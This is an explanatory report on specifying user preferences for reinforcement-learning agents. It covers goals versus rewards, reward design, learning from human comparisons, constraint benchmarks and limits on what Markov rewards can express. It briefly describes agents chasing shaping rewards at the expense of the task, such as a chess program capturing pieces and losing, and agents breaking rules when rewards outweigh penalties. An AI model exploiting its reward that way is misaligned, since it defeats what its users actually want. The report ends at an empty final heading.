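# Specifying and Checking User Preferences for Reinforcement Learning Agents Beyond Reward Functions

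## How does a preference differ from a goal and a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, calculated by a rule that a designer chooses. Researchers have trained simulated robots, game players and language models this way.

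A user of an agent has a goal, which is what they want done, and often also a preference, which is how they want it done. For example, someone who sends a robot to fetch a tool may want it to keep out of a particular room on the way. A preference is only useful if the user can state it precisely, training can make the agent respect it, and somebody can check afterwards whether the agent did.

### A ladder and two ways to get one

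*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) uses a small task that illustrates all the basic terms. A robot moves around a seven-by-seven grid in a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft. The grid contains some planks, a crafting station, a target and a storage area with a broken ladder inside. The robot starts without a ladder and has to drop one at the target. It can either pick up planks and craft a ladder at the station, or fetch the broken ladder from the storage area and repair it at the station. It then walks to the cell next to the target, turns to face it and drops the ladder. The user wants the robot to stay out of the storage area.

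A *state* describes the situation at one moment: the robot's cell, the direction it faces, what it carries, and which objects are still lying around. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state. Here it can turn left or right, move forward, pick up an object, craft, drop the ladder at the target, or do nothing. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the wheels sometimes slip, moving forward might work nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was.

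The *reward function* R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each of these steps. In this example, delivering the ladder gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a *discount* on later ones. A reward that arrives k steps after the first step is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, delivering the ladder on step 14 gives a return of 0.95¹³, or about 0.51, and delivering it on step 20 gives about 0.38.

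A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, a discount factor and the possible starting states. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a small MDP as a graph in which the nodes are states and the arrows are actions with their rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The state therefore has to include any part of the past that still affects what can happen next. For example, it has to include what the robot is carrying, because the robot cannot drop a ladder it does not have. The state leaves out whether the robot has ever entered the storage area, unless the designer adds that fact, because it does not affect what the robot can do next.

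A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and training is a search for such a policy. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a policy.

The last term, *proposition*, comes from logic and means a statement about a state that is either true or false, such as `in_storage_area` or `has_ladder`. Soni and colleagues also call propositions "concepts" because they are meant to be ideas the user already has.

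### Same delivery, different verdicts

Here are two trajectories for the ladder task, on an imagined map where the planks are farther away than the storage area. The step counts are made up for illustration.

| | Planks route | Storage route |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the material | picks up planks | enters the storage area, picks up the broken ladder |
| At the crafting station | crafts a ladder | repairs the ladder |
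| At the target | drops the ladder | drops the ladder |
| Length | 20 steps | 14 steps |
| Return (γ = 0.95) | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Goal reached | yes | yes |
| Preference respected | yes | no |

The goal is the set of states in which the ladder is at the target, and an observer can check it from the final state alone. The observer needs the whole trajectory to check the preference, because `in_storage_area` must be false in every state. The return is a single number. With these rewards, it depends only on how soon the ladder arrives, so the storage route has the higher return.

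A designer could change the rewards until the planks route had the higher return, so that the reward also encoded the preference. The preference would stay the same, and the user would still judge the robot by it, whether or not the new rewards led the robot to take that route.

Researchers in automated planning, where a program computes a sequence of actions from a known model of the world, distinguished goals from preferences earlier. In *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, Son and Pontelli (2005) write that a plan must satisfy the goal but need not satisfy the preferences. Their example is a trip with three legs and ten means of transport for each. All 1,000 possible plans reach the destination, including one that consists of walking the entire way. A program can easily find one of these plans, but it is hard to find one that a particular traveller would accept.

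In their example, a man wants to get to the airport and would rather take a taxi than drive. If no taxi is available and the taxi is a preference, he drives. If it is a strict requirement, no plan exists and he misses his flight. "Stay out of the storage area" is ambiguous in the same way. On a map without planks, the robot enters storage if this is a preference, but the user gets no ladder if it is a requirement. In the ladder task, both routes are open, so the robot can follow the wish under either reading, and a user may well not have thought about which one they mean.

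Son and Pontelli also distinguish preferences by whether they concern a state, an action or a whole trajectory. *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a survey of one family of planning methods, still lists preferences about actions and about trajectories among the most common types. Not wanting to call a taxi is a preference about an action, while not wanting to see a taxi outside the house is a preference about states, which a taxi that arrives uncalled would violate. In the ladder task, "do not pick up the broken ladder" and "do not enter the storage area" have the same effect if the robot's only reason to enter is to fetch the broken ladder. But a robot that takes a short cut through storage while carrying planks violates the second preference and not the first.

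### The two jobs of a reward

People confuse rewards with preferences partly because designers use rewards both to define a task and to lay "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it efficiently. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes these two uses, following earlier work.

The reward of 1 for a delivered ladder defines the task but is a poor training signal. A robot that starts by acting randomly will seldom pick up planks, craft a ladder, carry it across the grid and drop it in the right place, so it receives 0 almost every time and has little to learn from. A designer might therefore add a small reward for picking up planks, although nobody wants planks picked up for their own sake. The risk is that the agent will pursue the added reward at the expense of the task. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture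 pieces and lose the game. The usual advice is therefore to base the reward on what the agent should achieve, not on how it should do so.

A user's preference does not fit this scheme well. Like a bread crumb, it concerns method, but the user actually wants it, just as they want the ladder.

Abel and colleagues separate the question of what the task is from the question of which signal conveys it to the agent, and they treat reward as an answer to only the second. In their account, one form a task can take is an ordering of trajectories, which can include details of how the agent reaches a goal. Their example is "Safely reach the goal in less than thirty steps", with a subgoal in under twenty steps as an acceptable alternative. The ladder user has an ordering that places the planks route above the storage route. Whether some set of rewards reproduces that ordering is a mathematical question,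 which remains even when it is clear what the user wants.

### Getting the preference across

**Writing the reward by hand.** The obvious approach is to add a penalty for entering storage. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how easily hand-written numbers go wrong. It tested 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions on a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. All of them followed the intuitive order, with lava lowest, ordinary cells in between and the goal highest. In 90.5% of cases the resulting policy was dominated, meaning that another policy did at least as well at every point in time both at reaching the goal and at avoiding the lava, and did better on at least one of them at some point.

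One of Zhou and colleagues' bad examples gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary cell and 0 for the goal, with γ = 0.9. Endless wandering then earns a total of −0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −9, while lava ends the run with −1, so the agent has little reason to be careful around lava. They prove that, in tasks with one class of obstacles and one class of goals, this is prevented if the reward for an obstacle is below the total for endless wandering and the reward for the goal is above it. The 90.5% shows that putting the outcomes in the right order is not enough, but it comes from random numbers on a single tiny grid, so it does not estimate how often engineers make mistakes.

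Soni and colleagues point out a more basic obstacle for lay users. If the agent works from camera images or some internal code, the user has no variable named "storage area" to attach a penalty to.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better instead of scoring them. A neural network learns to predict rewards from these answers, while the agent trains on the predicted rewards and produces new clips to compare. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to A and B, the modelled probability that the person prefers the clip with total A is eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ), or about 73% when A = 3 and B = 2. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the recorded answers.

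A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. Most people can recognise a backflip, but it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for one. On standard simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 human answers performed nearly as well as one trained with the true reward.

The method became the basis for training language models on human feedback, and robotics researchers still build on it. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) fits its preference models with the 2017 procedure, using 100,000 comparisons drawn from 500 runs. A persistent weakness is that people judge a stretch of behaviour, while training the agent requires estimates of how good each step was. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) attribute poor learning in existing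 methods to the unreliable step-by-step estimates that result.

In the ladder example, comparing clips seems a roundabout way to express a simple preference. Suppose the robot moves aimlessly in a corner in one clip and walks briskly into storage in another. The user dislikes both, and either answer mixes a judgement about the robot's competence with a judgement about the room. Soni and colleagues object more generally that comparisons make the user give feedback on the entire task and don't let them restrict it to the preference.

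*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot arm trained on the task reward alone swung clockwise to its target because that was the efficient path. When the training added a reward inferred from sets of preferred and non-preferred motions, the arm swung counterclockwise and earned somewhat less task reward. The result shows that examples can convey a preference about how the arm moves, although a user could have stated this particular preference in one word, "counterclockwise".

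The user can instead state the preference in symbols, for example that the proposition `in_storage_area` should never be true. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that people should be able to instruct AI systems this way even if the systems reason differently internally. They accept that comparisons could in theory convey any preference, but call them "wildly cumbersome" for preferences the user can put into words.

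Symbols require *grounding*, a link between each proposition and the agent's own data. Often this is a classifier that detects from an image of the grid whether the robot is in storage. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that a learned grounding will be noisy at best, and someone has to supply the examples for it. In the ladder study, this took more than 300 labels from a simulated user, though later users can reuse the concept. Soni and colleagues did not train a comparison-based agent on the ladder task, so their claim that comparisons would need more feedback there is plausible but untested.

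Symbols fail when users can't put a preference into words, and the standard example is graceful movement. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) describes a simulated humanoid whose hand-designed reward covers speed and control force. The humanoid learns to run at the required speed but moves unnaturally, and a non-expert would struggle to write down what the reward is missing.

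The same user might still be able to say "more softly" or "smaller steps". Guan and colleagues built a system that uses this partial knowledge. It first learns what such attributes look like from roughly 200 clips labelled by the developers, and the user then asks for more or less of each attribute. Across four tasks and nine attributes, users needed about ten rounds of feedback, whereas the 2017 method needed hundreds of answers per task. This reduces the user's work, and the overall saving grows as more users share the developers' initial labelling.

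The best measurements of how much of what people want can be put into words concern texts. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared explicit criteria with a model trained directly on the texts as predictors of which texts people favour. Explicit criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. These percentages may not apply to physical movement, which people probably have fewer words to describe. Spangher and colleagues also found that the more weight a preference model gave to the stated criteria, the less it captured of the preferences that nobody had managed to state.

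## Does an agent trained on reward alone respect a preference it was never given?

An agent trained on reward alone respects such a preference only by coincidence, when the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the behaviour the user wanted. In experiments, such agents may or may not respect the preference, depending largely on the task and rewards the experimenter chose.

### The ladder robot without the preference

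Soni and colleagues trained a reward-only agent on the ladder task as a baseline for their own method. They placed the objects at random to make ten maps and trained the robot with tabular Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The number estimates the return the agent will get if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. After each step, the algorithm updates the entry for the action just taken:

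Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for the next state, and α controls how much each update changes the entry. The trained robot takes the action with the highest entry. A user's wish about the storage area can affect this table only through r.

The baseline robot delivered the ladder on all ten maps but broke the preference each time. Soni and colleagues report a goal rate of 1.0 and a joint rate of 0.0, where the joint rate is the share of runs that reach the goal and also respect the preference.

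The zero is less informative than it looks because the reward settled the baseline's result in advance. The robot received 1 for delivering the ladder and lost 0.0045 for each step, but it also received an extra 2 for picking up the broken ladder. Soni and colleagues added the extra 2 so that the best policy would break the preference. If a robot trained with their method then stayed out of storage, they could credit the method rather than luck. This is a sensible way to test a method, but it leaves the baseline no reason to avoid storage. Ignoring discounting, the planks route would have to be 445 steps shorter than the storage route to make up for losing the extra 2, and the whole grid has 49 cells. The result shows that the agent follows the reward, but not how often ordinary rewards conflict with what users want.

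*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the conflict into the layout of the task. It puts a newcomer into a simulated café or shop that has an arbitrary local rule, such as which door to leave by. In every test episode, the shortest path breaks the rule. An agent that ignores the rule and takes the shortest path therefore fails every time, just like the ladder robot.

### One step is enough

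Without the extra 2 and with no discounting, a successful run of n steps in the ladder task has a return of 1 − 0.0045n. The 14-step storage route from the imagined map in the previous section would earn 0.937, and the 20-step planks route would earn 0.910. If the storage route were only one step shorter, its return would still be higher by 0.0045. The size of the gap does not affect which policy is optimal, although the agent may take longer to learn that policy when the gap is small.

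On a map where the planks are closer, the same robot would stay out of storage even if nobody had asked it to. Soni and colleagues report no run without the extra 2, so their results don't show on how many of the ten maps the robot would have favoured storage anyway.

If the two routes are equally long, both are optimal and the choice between them is arbitrary. It may depend on the order in which the program lists the actions, or on small errors left in the table. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, gives an example from FrozenLake, a standard grid task in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves and earn the same reward, but only one crosses a square labelled "act". If a user wanted the agent to keep off that square, the agent would have no reason to prefer the path that avoids it. Bacchiani also warns that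 a difference between two trained policies may come only from tie-breaking.

Suppose a second user doesn't mind the robot entering storage but wants it to leave the planks alone, because they are meant for a fence. Training on the delivery reward is identical for both users. Every delivery involves either the planks or the storage area, so whichever route the robot learns, it completes the task in a way that at least one of them doesn't want.

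Such violations have three causes. The preference may be missing from the reward, it may be in the reward but outweighed by something else, or the agent's state may not include the information the preference depends on. Distinguishing these causes matters because a change that fixes one may not fix another.

### The preference is missing from the reward

The broadest recent measurements come from *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which has eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Every task has a reward for getting something done and a separate cost for breaking a rule about how to do it, such as a speed limit. The paper calls these rules safety constraints, but they work like the preferences discussed here. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per run stays below 25.

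One of their agents ignored the costs completely. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts a neural network in small steps towards actions that earned more reward than expected. Tomilin and colleagues trained it for 500 million steps on each task and repeated this with ten random seeds. Its average costs were as follows, with the safe results in bold:

| Task | What adds to the cost | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
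|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Pathway | stepping into marked zones, falling | **15.0** | **21.8** | 36.7 |
| Humanoid Height | rising above a low ceiling | **20.2** | 52.1 | 53.8 |
| Point Circle | leaving the arena, entering hazards | 45.0 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| Spider Lift | putting certain feet on the floor | 59.5 | 59.1 | 135.9 |
| Reacher Reach | moving the arm across hazards | 84.8 | 74.1 | 105.6 |
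| Point Goal | touching or entering hazards | 100.4 | 97.3 | 192.7 |
| Point Push | touching or entering hazards | 227.7 | 368.1 | 461.3 |
| Humanoid Velocity | exceeding a speed limit | 1,153.0 | 1,244.7 | 606.5 |

The agent complied in 3 of the 24 cases. Because Tomilin and colleagues designed the tasks so that a high reward would usually come with a high cost, this is not an estimate of how often reward-only agents comply in general.

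Point Circle is the clearest example of a missing preference. The robot earns reward by circling at a set distance from a central point, and the permitted area shrinks at the higher levels. The agent's reward was about 127 at all three levels, while its cost more than doubled. In a Level 3 run that Tomilin and colleagues plot, the robot circles outside the boundary the whole time. Its behaviour had not changed when the rule did, and nobody could have seen this from the reward alone.

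Breaking a rule does not have to pay well. In Point Goal, the robot drives to one target after another in an arena with hazards. In one plotted run, the reward-only agent cut straight through the hazards and reached 33 targets, while an agent whose training took the cost into account drove around most of them and reached 31. The difference is small, but it was enough, much like the single step in the ladder task. In Humanoid Velocity the rule was expensive to follow. The reward-only agent earned 5,376 at Level 1, and the best agent that stayed within the cost limit earned 2,443. (The lower cost at Level 3 is probably not a sign of restraint. The agent's reward also fell by more than half, so the humanoid had probably learned to run less well.)

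The three cases of compliance need qualifying. A cost of 15.0 is below the limit but not zero, so the walker still broke the rule to some extent and would not have satisfied a user who wanted it never to step into a marked zone. The compliance was also fragile. It disappeared in Walker Pathway when the zones were packed more closely together, and in Humanoid Height when the ceiling was lowered from 1.30 to 1.15 metres.

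Whether a reward-only agent complied also depended on the training algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues trained a second reward-only agent with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience and encourages varied actions. On Humanoid Height at Level 1, this agent exceeded the cost limit that the PPO agent had stayed within. Both agents had the same task and reward, so the reward function alone was not enough to predict whether a trained agent would comply.

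Accidental compliance can also mislead people who test training methods. Bacchiani points out that a policy may satisfy a rule because the task reward already produces the same behaviour, in which case adding the rule to training changed nothing. On Humanoid Height at Level 1, all the methods Tomilin and colleagues compared in their main experiments stayed within the limit, including the one that ignored it. Success on that task is therefore no evidence that a method teaches agents to respect the limit. A reward-only baseline is worth running because it exposes such cases.

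### The preference is outweighed

An agent can also break a rule that its reward does include. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a grid they call the slippery cliff, where the agent has to reach a goal without touching lava. On slippery tiles, the agent has a 0.1 chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tile's tilt. It receives 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into lava.

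They trained one agent with PPO alone. Two others used a version of PPO with a shield, which blocks actions whose risk of leading to lava exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 0.01 for one shield and 0.001 for the other. Results are averages over five runs. The agents with shields earned high rewards early in training and seldom touched lava. The agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into lava throughout training.

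A reward like this can make some risk worthwhile. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and a perfectly safe route takes five steps longer than a risky one. Arriving five steps later multiplies the value of the goal by 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. If the risky route ends in lava with probability p, its expected reward on the same scale is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, so the risky route is better whenever p is below about 2.4%. With these numbers, an optimal agent would accept falling into lava in one run out of fifty to save five steps. The user may well disagree with that choice, even though the training worked correctly.

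This may not explain all the falls in the experiment. Pranger and Könighofer counted violations during training, when a PPO agent still chooses some actions at random to explore. Some falls may have come from this exploration rather than from a risk the agent had learned to take, and the experiment does not separate the two.

In their second environment, the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a patrolling opponent, and it receives −1 if the opponent catches it. The agent without a shield never learned to avoid the opponent. Avoiding it would have earned more reward, so the agent failed because it had not learned the task, not because the reward outweighed the preference. Its reward stayed low, which would have alerted a designer to the problem, whereas on the slippery cliff the reward looked acceptable.

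*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) measured the finished policies, so its results are not confused with unsafe behavior during exploration. The researchers trained agents using Q-learning with a strong penalty for safety violations, and repeated each experiment 100 times. In their "crossroads" task, the agent chooses one of two roads at the start and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state at every step. Without a shield, the final policy had a 40.1% chance of an unsafe run. It earned a reward of 9.57, compared with about 5.12 for policies that took the safe road.

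Brorholt and colleagues explain that the frequent positive rewards outweighed the occasional penalty. If the risk is the same at every step, 40.1% over 100 steps is about 0.5% per step. A hypothetical penalty of 100 would then lower the agent's average reward by only about half a point per step, and the risky road would remain the better choice if it earned more than that in extra reward. A penalty that looks large to the designer can therefore have little effect on the agent's choice when its probability is low.

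The result was more extreme in the "gravity" task, where the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and may get dragged in. The agent without a shield earned 30.35, and 99.2% of its runs were unsafe. An agent with a shield based on the true probabilities earned 19.86, and 4.5% of its runs were unsafe. Judged by reward alone, the unshielded agent was much better. This report later discusses whether a designer should respond with a larger penalty, a limit on violations or a shield.

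### The state does not show what the preference concerns

The robot's current cell shows whether it is violating the user's wish to keep it out of storage. Many other preferences cannot be checked this way. Suppose the user wants the robot to visit storage at some point before it delivers the ladder. The state does not record past visits, so a policy has to treat a robot that has already been to storage the same as one that has not, if everything else is the same. Some routes include the visit anyway, such as the one that uses the broken ladder, but on other routes the robot cannot tell whether it still has to go.

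A reward for being in storage does not solve this, because the robot could collect it repeatedly by going in and out. Soni and colleagues suggest adding a flag to the state that becomes true on the first visit and stays true. The designer can then reward the step that changes the flag, so the robot can earn the reward only once.

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar example, reaching a goal after visiting a checkpoint, and argues that simple numerical penalties cannot express it. (LTL stands for linear temporal logic, which is used to make statements about sequences of events.) That argument holds for penalties that depend only on what the agent is doing now. But if the state includes a flag for whether the agent has visited the checkpoint, the designer can penalise the agent for reaching the goal while the flag is false.

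Agents need this kind of extra information to follow some of the rules used by Li and colleagues. One type of rule requires an agent to visit a certain zone before it sits down, and another allows movement only on particular turns. An agent that sees only everyone's current position cannot tell whether sitting down or moving is allowed at that moment. It would need a record of its own past for the first type and a clock for the second.

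The missing information may also concern the present. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner may want it to keep quiet while the baby is asleep. If the robot has no microphone, clock or other clue about the baby, it can't tell naps from any other time. Penalising it for cleaning during naps then only lowers its average reward for cleaning. The robot will still clean during naps unless the penalty is large enough to make it stop cleaning altogether.

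## Can every preference be written as a reward function?

Some preferences that take one sentence to state cannot be written as a reward function that depends only on the current step. Many of them can be written this way if the agent's state includes some memory of the past, but a few still cannot.

The opposite view is called the *reward hypothesis*. Abel and colleagues quote a version that goes back to Richard Sutton in 2004, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. If this is right, a user never needs another language to express a preference, although the right numbers may be hard to find.

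The wish about the storage area fits the hypothesis. Suppose that moves never fail and that the robot receives 1 for delivering the ladder, which ends the run, and −1 for every step it spends in storage. If it enters storage and delivers later, discounting makes the later 1 worth less than the earlier −1, so the return is negative. If it never delivers, the return is zero or negative. The return is therefore positive exactly when the robot delivers the ladder and stays out of storage. This reward is a *Markov reward function* because it depends only on the current state, action and next state.

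### What counts as expressing a preference

A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, because doubling every reward in a task doubles all the returns without changing the ranking of the policies. Abel and Ho therefore compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences over policies to its meaning in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026).

Abel and colleagues describe such preferences in three ways, all without referring to rewards. They consider only deterministic policies, under which an agent always takes the same action in the same state.

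- A *set of acceptable policies* divides the policies into good and bad ones. A reward expresses it if all the good policies tie for the highest expected return from the start state and every bad policy has a lower one. In a looser version, the good policies may have different returns as long as each of them beats every bad policy.
- An *order on policies* can have more than two levels and can leave some pairs unranked. The expected returns have to agree with it.
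- An *order on trajectories* ranks runs of a fixed length, whichever policy produced them. Here the returns of the runs have to agree with the order.

The reward of 1 and −1 for the ladder robot meets the looser version of the first definition because the robot still earns more for a fast delivery than for a slow one.

Abel and colleagues prove that, under each of the three definitions, there are preferences in some environments that no Markov reward function can express.

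### Going round in circles

One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's cell. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down.

The reason for the failure is easiest to see in a variant from Abel and colleagues, in which a robot should go all the way around an obstacle in either direction. Suppose some reward makes both directions optimal. Both policies pass through every cell of the loop, so in every cell a clockwise step and a counterclockwise step are equally good. Any policy that picks one of these two steps in each cell is then optimal too, including one that steps clockwise from the first cell and counterclockwise from the second, so that the robot paces between those two cells forever. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which can't be determined from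 its current cell alone.

A reward function also cannot rank one policy above another if the two produce identical runs. For example, a robot that starts in a fixed cell on an open grid and always moves right never leaves its row. No reward can rank it above a robot that moves right in that row but would move up anywhere else.

### Two rooms, two chores

The smallest example has two states and two actions. A robot moves between room 0 and room 1, starting in room 0. In each room it either waters the plants (w) or vacuums (v), then goes to the other room. The user wants one room watered and the other vacuumed, and does not mind which.

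Write r₀(w) for the reward for watering in room 0, and so on. The robot is in room 0 on the first, third and fifth steps, so the discounts there are 1, γ², γ⁴ and so on, which add up to K = 1/(1 − γ²). The discounts for room 1 add up to γK. The four policies have these returns:

| Room 0 | Room 1 | Wanted? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | vacuum | yes | K[r₀(w) + γr₁(v)] |
| vacuum | water | yes | K[r₀(v) + γr₁(w)] |
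| water | water | no | K[r₀(w) + γr₁(w)] |
| vacuum | vacuum | no | K[r₀(v) + γr₁(v)] |

The two wanted policies have the same total return as the two unwanted ones, because both totals contain the same four rewards. If the wanted policies are both optimal, with return M, then the unwanted returns also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, the highest available return, so both must equal M. All four policies are then optimal, and the robot has no reason to avoid watering both rooms. The looser definition also fails, because the totals could not be equal if each wanted return were higher than each unwanted one.

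Abel and colleagues add that no other choice of discount factor or transition probabilities would rescue this preference.

A designer could get around the problem by choosing for the user, for example by rewarding only "water room 0, vacuum room 1". *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this always works, because every deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward. But the agent can then no longer find out which arrangement is easier, and the designer has to work out a whole acceptable policy in advance, which is usually the agent's job. The paper also points out that training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy. A reward should therefore rank imperfect policies correctly too, and Skalse and Abate mostly ask for one that ranks all policies correctly.

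### Letting a computer look for the reward

For a known environment, a computer can work out whether a suitable reward exists. Let ρ(s, a) be the discounted number of times that a policy is expected to take action a in state s. The policy's expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. The environment and the policy determine ρ, so only the rewards are unknown, and requiring one policy to have a higher expected return than another gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming is a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy such inequalities while maximizing some quantity.

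For a set of acceptable policies, the program of Abel and colleagues works as follows:

1. It computes ρ for every good policy, and for every bad policy that differs from a good one in a single state. They call these bad policies the *fringe*.
2. It requires all good policies to have the same return.
3. It requires every fringe policy to fall short of that return by at least ε, and makes ε as large as possible.
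4. If ε is above zero, it outputs the rewards. Otherwise it reports that none exist.

The program can leave out all the other bad policies. Changing the action in one state at a time can turn any of them into an optimal policy without ever lowering the return. That path must pass through a fringe policy, so the bad policy's return is no higher than that fringe policy's, which is lower than every good policy's. In the two-room example, the unwanted policies form the fringe. Their returns add up to 2M and each may be at most M − ε, so ε cannot be above zero and the program reports failure.

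The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input, but the input is hard to supply because it includes all the transition probabilities and a list of the acceptable policies. The ladder robot has seven actions and more than 100 states, so it has more than 10⁸⁴ deterministic policies, and nobody could list all the ones that stay out of storage.

Failures also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues ran the program on small random environments, by default with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward. The share that could be expressed dropped as the policies within a set became less alike. This experiment cannot show how often real preferences would fail, because people's wishes are not random sets. The policies that keep a robot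 out of storage, for example, share an obvious feature that a reward can refer to.

Another experiment used the program to compute a reward for a four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The acceptable policies were so cautious that, next to the fire, the agent never aimed in a direction from which a slip could take it into the fire. Q-learning quickly learned one of these policies with the computed reward, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

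A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the agent starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, and the user wants action *a* in room 1 and action *b* in room 2. In environment X, *a* means "stay" and *b* means "switch rooms", so an obedient agent ends up staying in room 1. In environment Y, *a* means "switch rooms" and *b* means "stay", so an obedient agent ends up staying in room 2. If the reward depends only on the room, it must be higher for room 1 to work in X and higher for room 2 to work in Y, so no single reward works in both.

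This counterexample requires the reward to depend only on the room, since a reward of 1 for *a* in room 1 and for *b* in room 2 would succeed in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar counterexamples exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they do not prove it. A designer with several candidate environments can put the inequalities for all of them into one linear program, which finds a common reward if there is one.

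### Five conditions under which a reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, defend a conditional version of the hypothesis. They start from preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A user prefers one policy to another if, from some length onward, they always prefer the histories it produces. Bowling and colleagues then list five axioms:

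- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the user prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
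- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same step t to the front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They hold exactly when some utility function u assigns a number to each history and the user always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The designer can then reward each step with the amount by which it raises u. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but each may depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom removes this dependence by requiring the utility of a step t followed by a history h to be r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) depends on the step alone. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five axioms hold if and only if a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, represents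 the preference.

The two-room preference breaks the fifth axiom. If the robot has watered room 0, the user prefers that it vacuum room 1, but if it has vacuumed room 0, the user prefers that it water room 1. The axiom allows an earlier step to weaken or cancel a preference about what follows, but not to reverse it.

A reward function also cannot express the preference between two robots that both move right along the same row, but for a different reason. Their histories are identical, and Bowling and colleagues assume that a user has no preference between policies with identical histories. This assumption matters little while both robots stay in that row, because no observer could tell them apart, but it matters once something pushes one of them into another row.

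People's wishes may not satisfy the other axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question two of them in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Completeness requires a user to rank any two outcomes or judge them equally good, which excludes a user who finds happiness and justice incomparable. Independence conflicts with the Allais paradox. Many people would take a sure million dollars over a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice only replaces an 89% chance of a million, which both options shared, with an 89% chance of nothing, and under independence that change should not affect which option people prefer.

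Preferences can also fail to be transitive. Suppose a user compares three robot gaits for precision, speed and stability, and prefers whichever gait wins on two of the three. Gait A ranks first, second and third on these features, B ranks second, third and first, and C ranks third, first and second. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No reward function can represent these preferences, because A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* gives this rule as an example, along with majority voting, which can produce a cycle even if each voter's preferences are transitive.

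### Limits, risk and keeping options open

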